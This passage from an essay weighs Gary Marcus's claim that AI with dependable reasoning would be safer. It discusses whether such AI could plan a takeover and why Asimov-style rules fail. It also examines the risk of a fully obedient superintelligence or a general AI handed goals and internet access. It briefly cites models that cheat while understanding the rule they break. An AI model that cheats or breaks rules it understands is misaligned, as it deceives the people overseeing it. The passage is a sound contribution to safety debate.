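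#### Would more reliable AI be more dangerous?

Marcus wants governments to fund AI with accurate models of the world and dependable reasoning. A system trying to take over would need both. In July 2025 he was partly reassured that Grok was not smart enough to plan world domination, but his own research programme is meant to remove that sort of limitation. According to the Antithesis talk, companies have quietly begun adopting symbolic methods, such as in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. If he is right that symbolic methods are what AI lacks, he should expect AGI sooner now than when the companies were ignoring his advice.

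He answers that AI with better understanding would also be safer. He doubts that anyone can make an AI behave well through training data alone, and thinks it must be able to represent moral principles and reason about them. An agent that really understood the instruction "don't cause harm to humans" would at least have a chance of following it.

Mowshowitz objects that rules of this kind are known not to work, and that Isaac Asimov's robot stories are largely about how they fail. A system can also understand a rule and still break it, as the cheating models in Christiano's account do.

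Obedient AI would not end the danger either. Mowshowitz reports that the physicist Michael Nielsen's main worry is a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner says, which he thinks would be destabilizing at best. Marcus likewise wrote in 2023 that controllable superintelligence has serious risks that depend on who controls it, and his fears about Musk are a version of this concern.

The best reply available to Marcus is that a system can be reliable without being generally powerful. He often mentions calculators, route planners and chess computers, which are far more dependable than LLMs within their own fields and threaten nobody. A trustworthy program for reading medical scans would be similar. The computer in *Star Trek*, his model of trustworthy AI, is a harder case for this reply because it is general. It mostly just answers questions, but its owner could give it a goal and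 access to the internet, as companies already do with LLMs.
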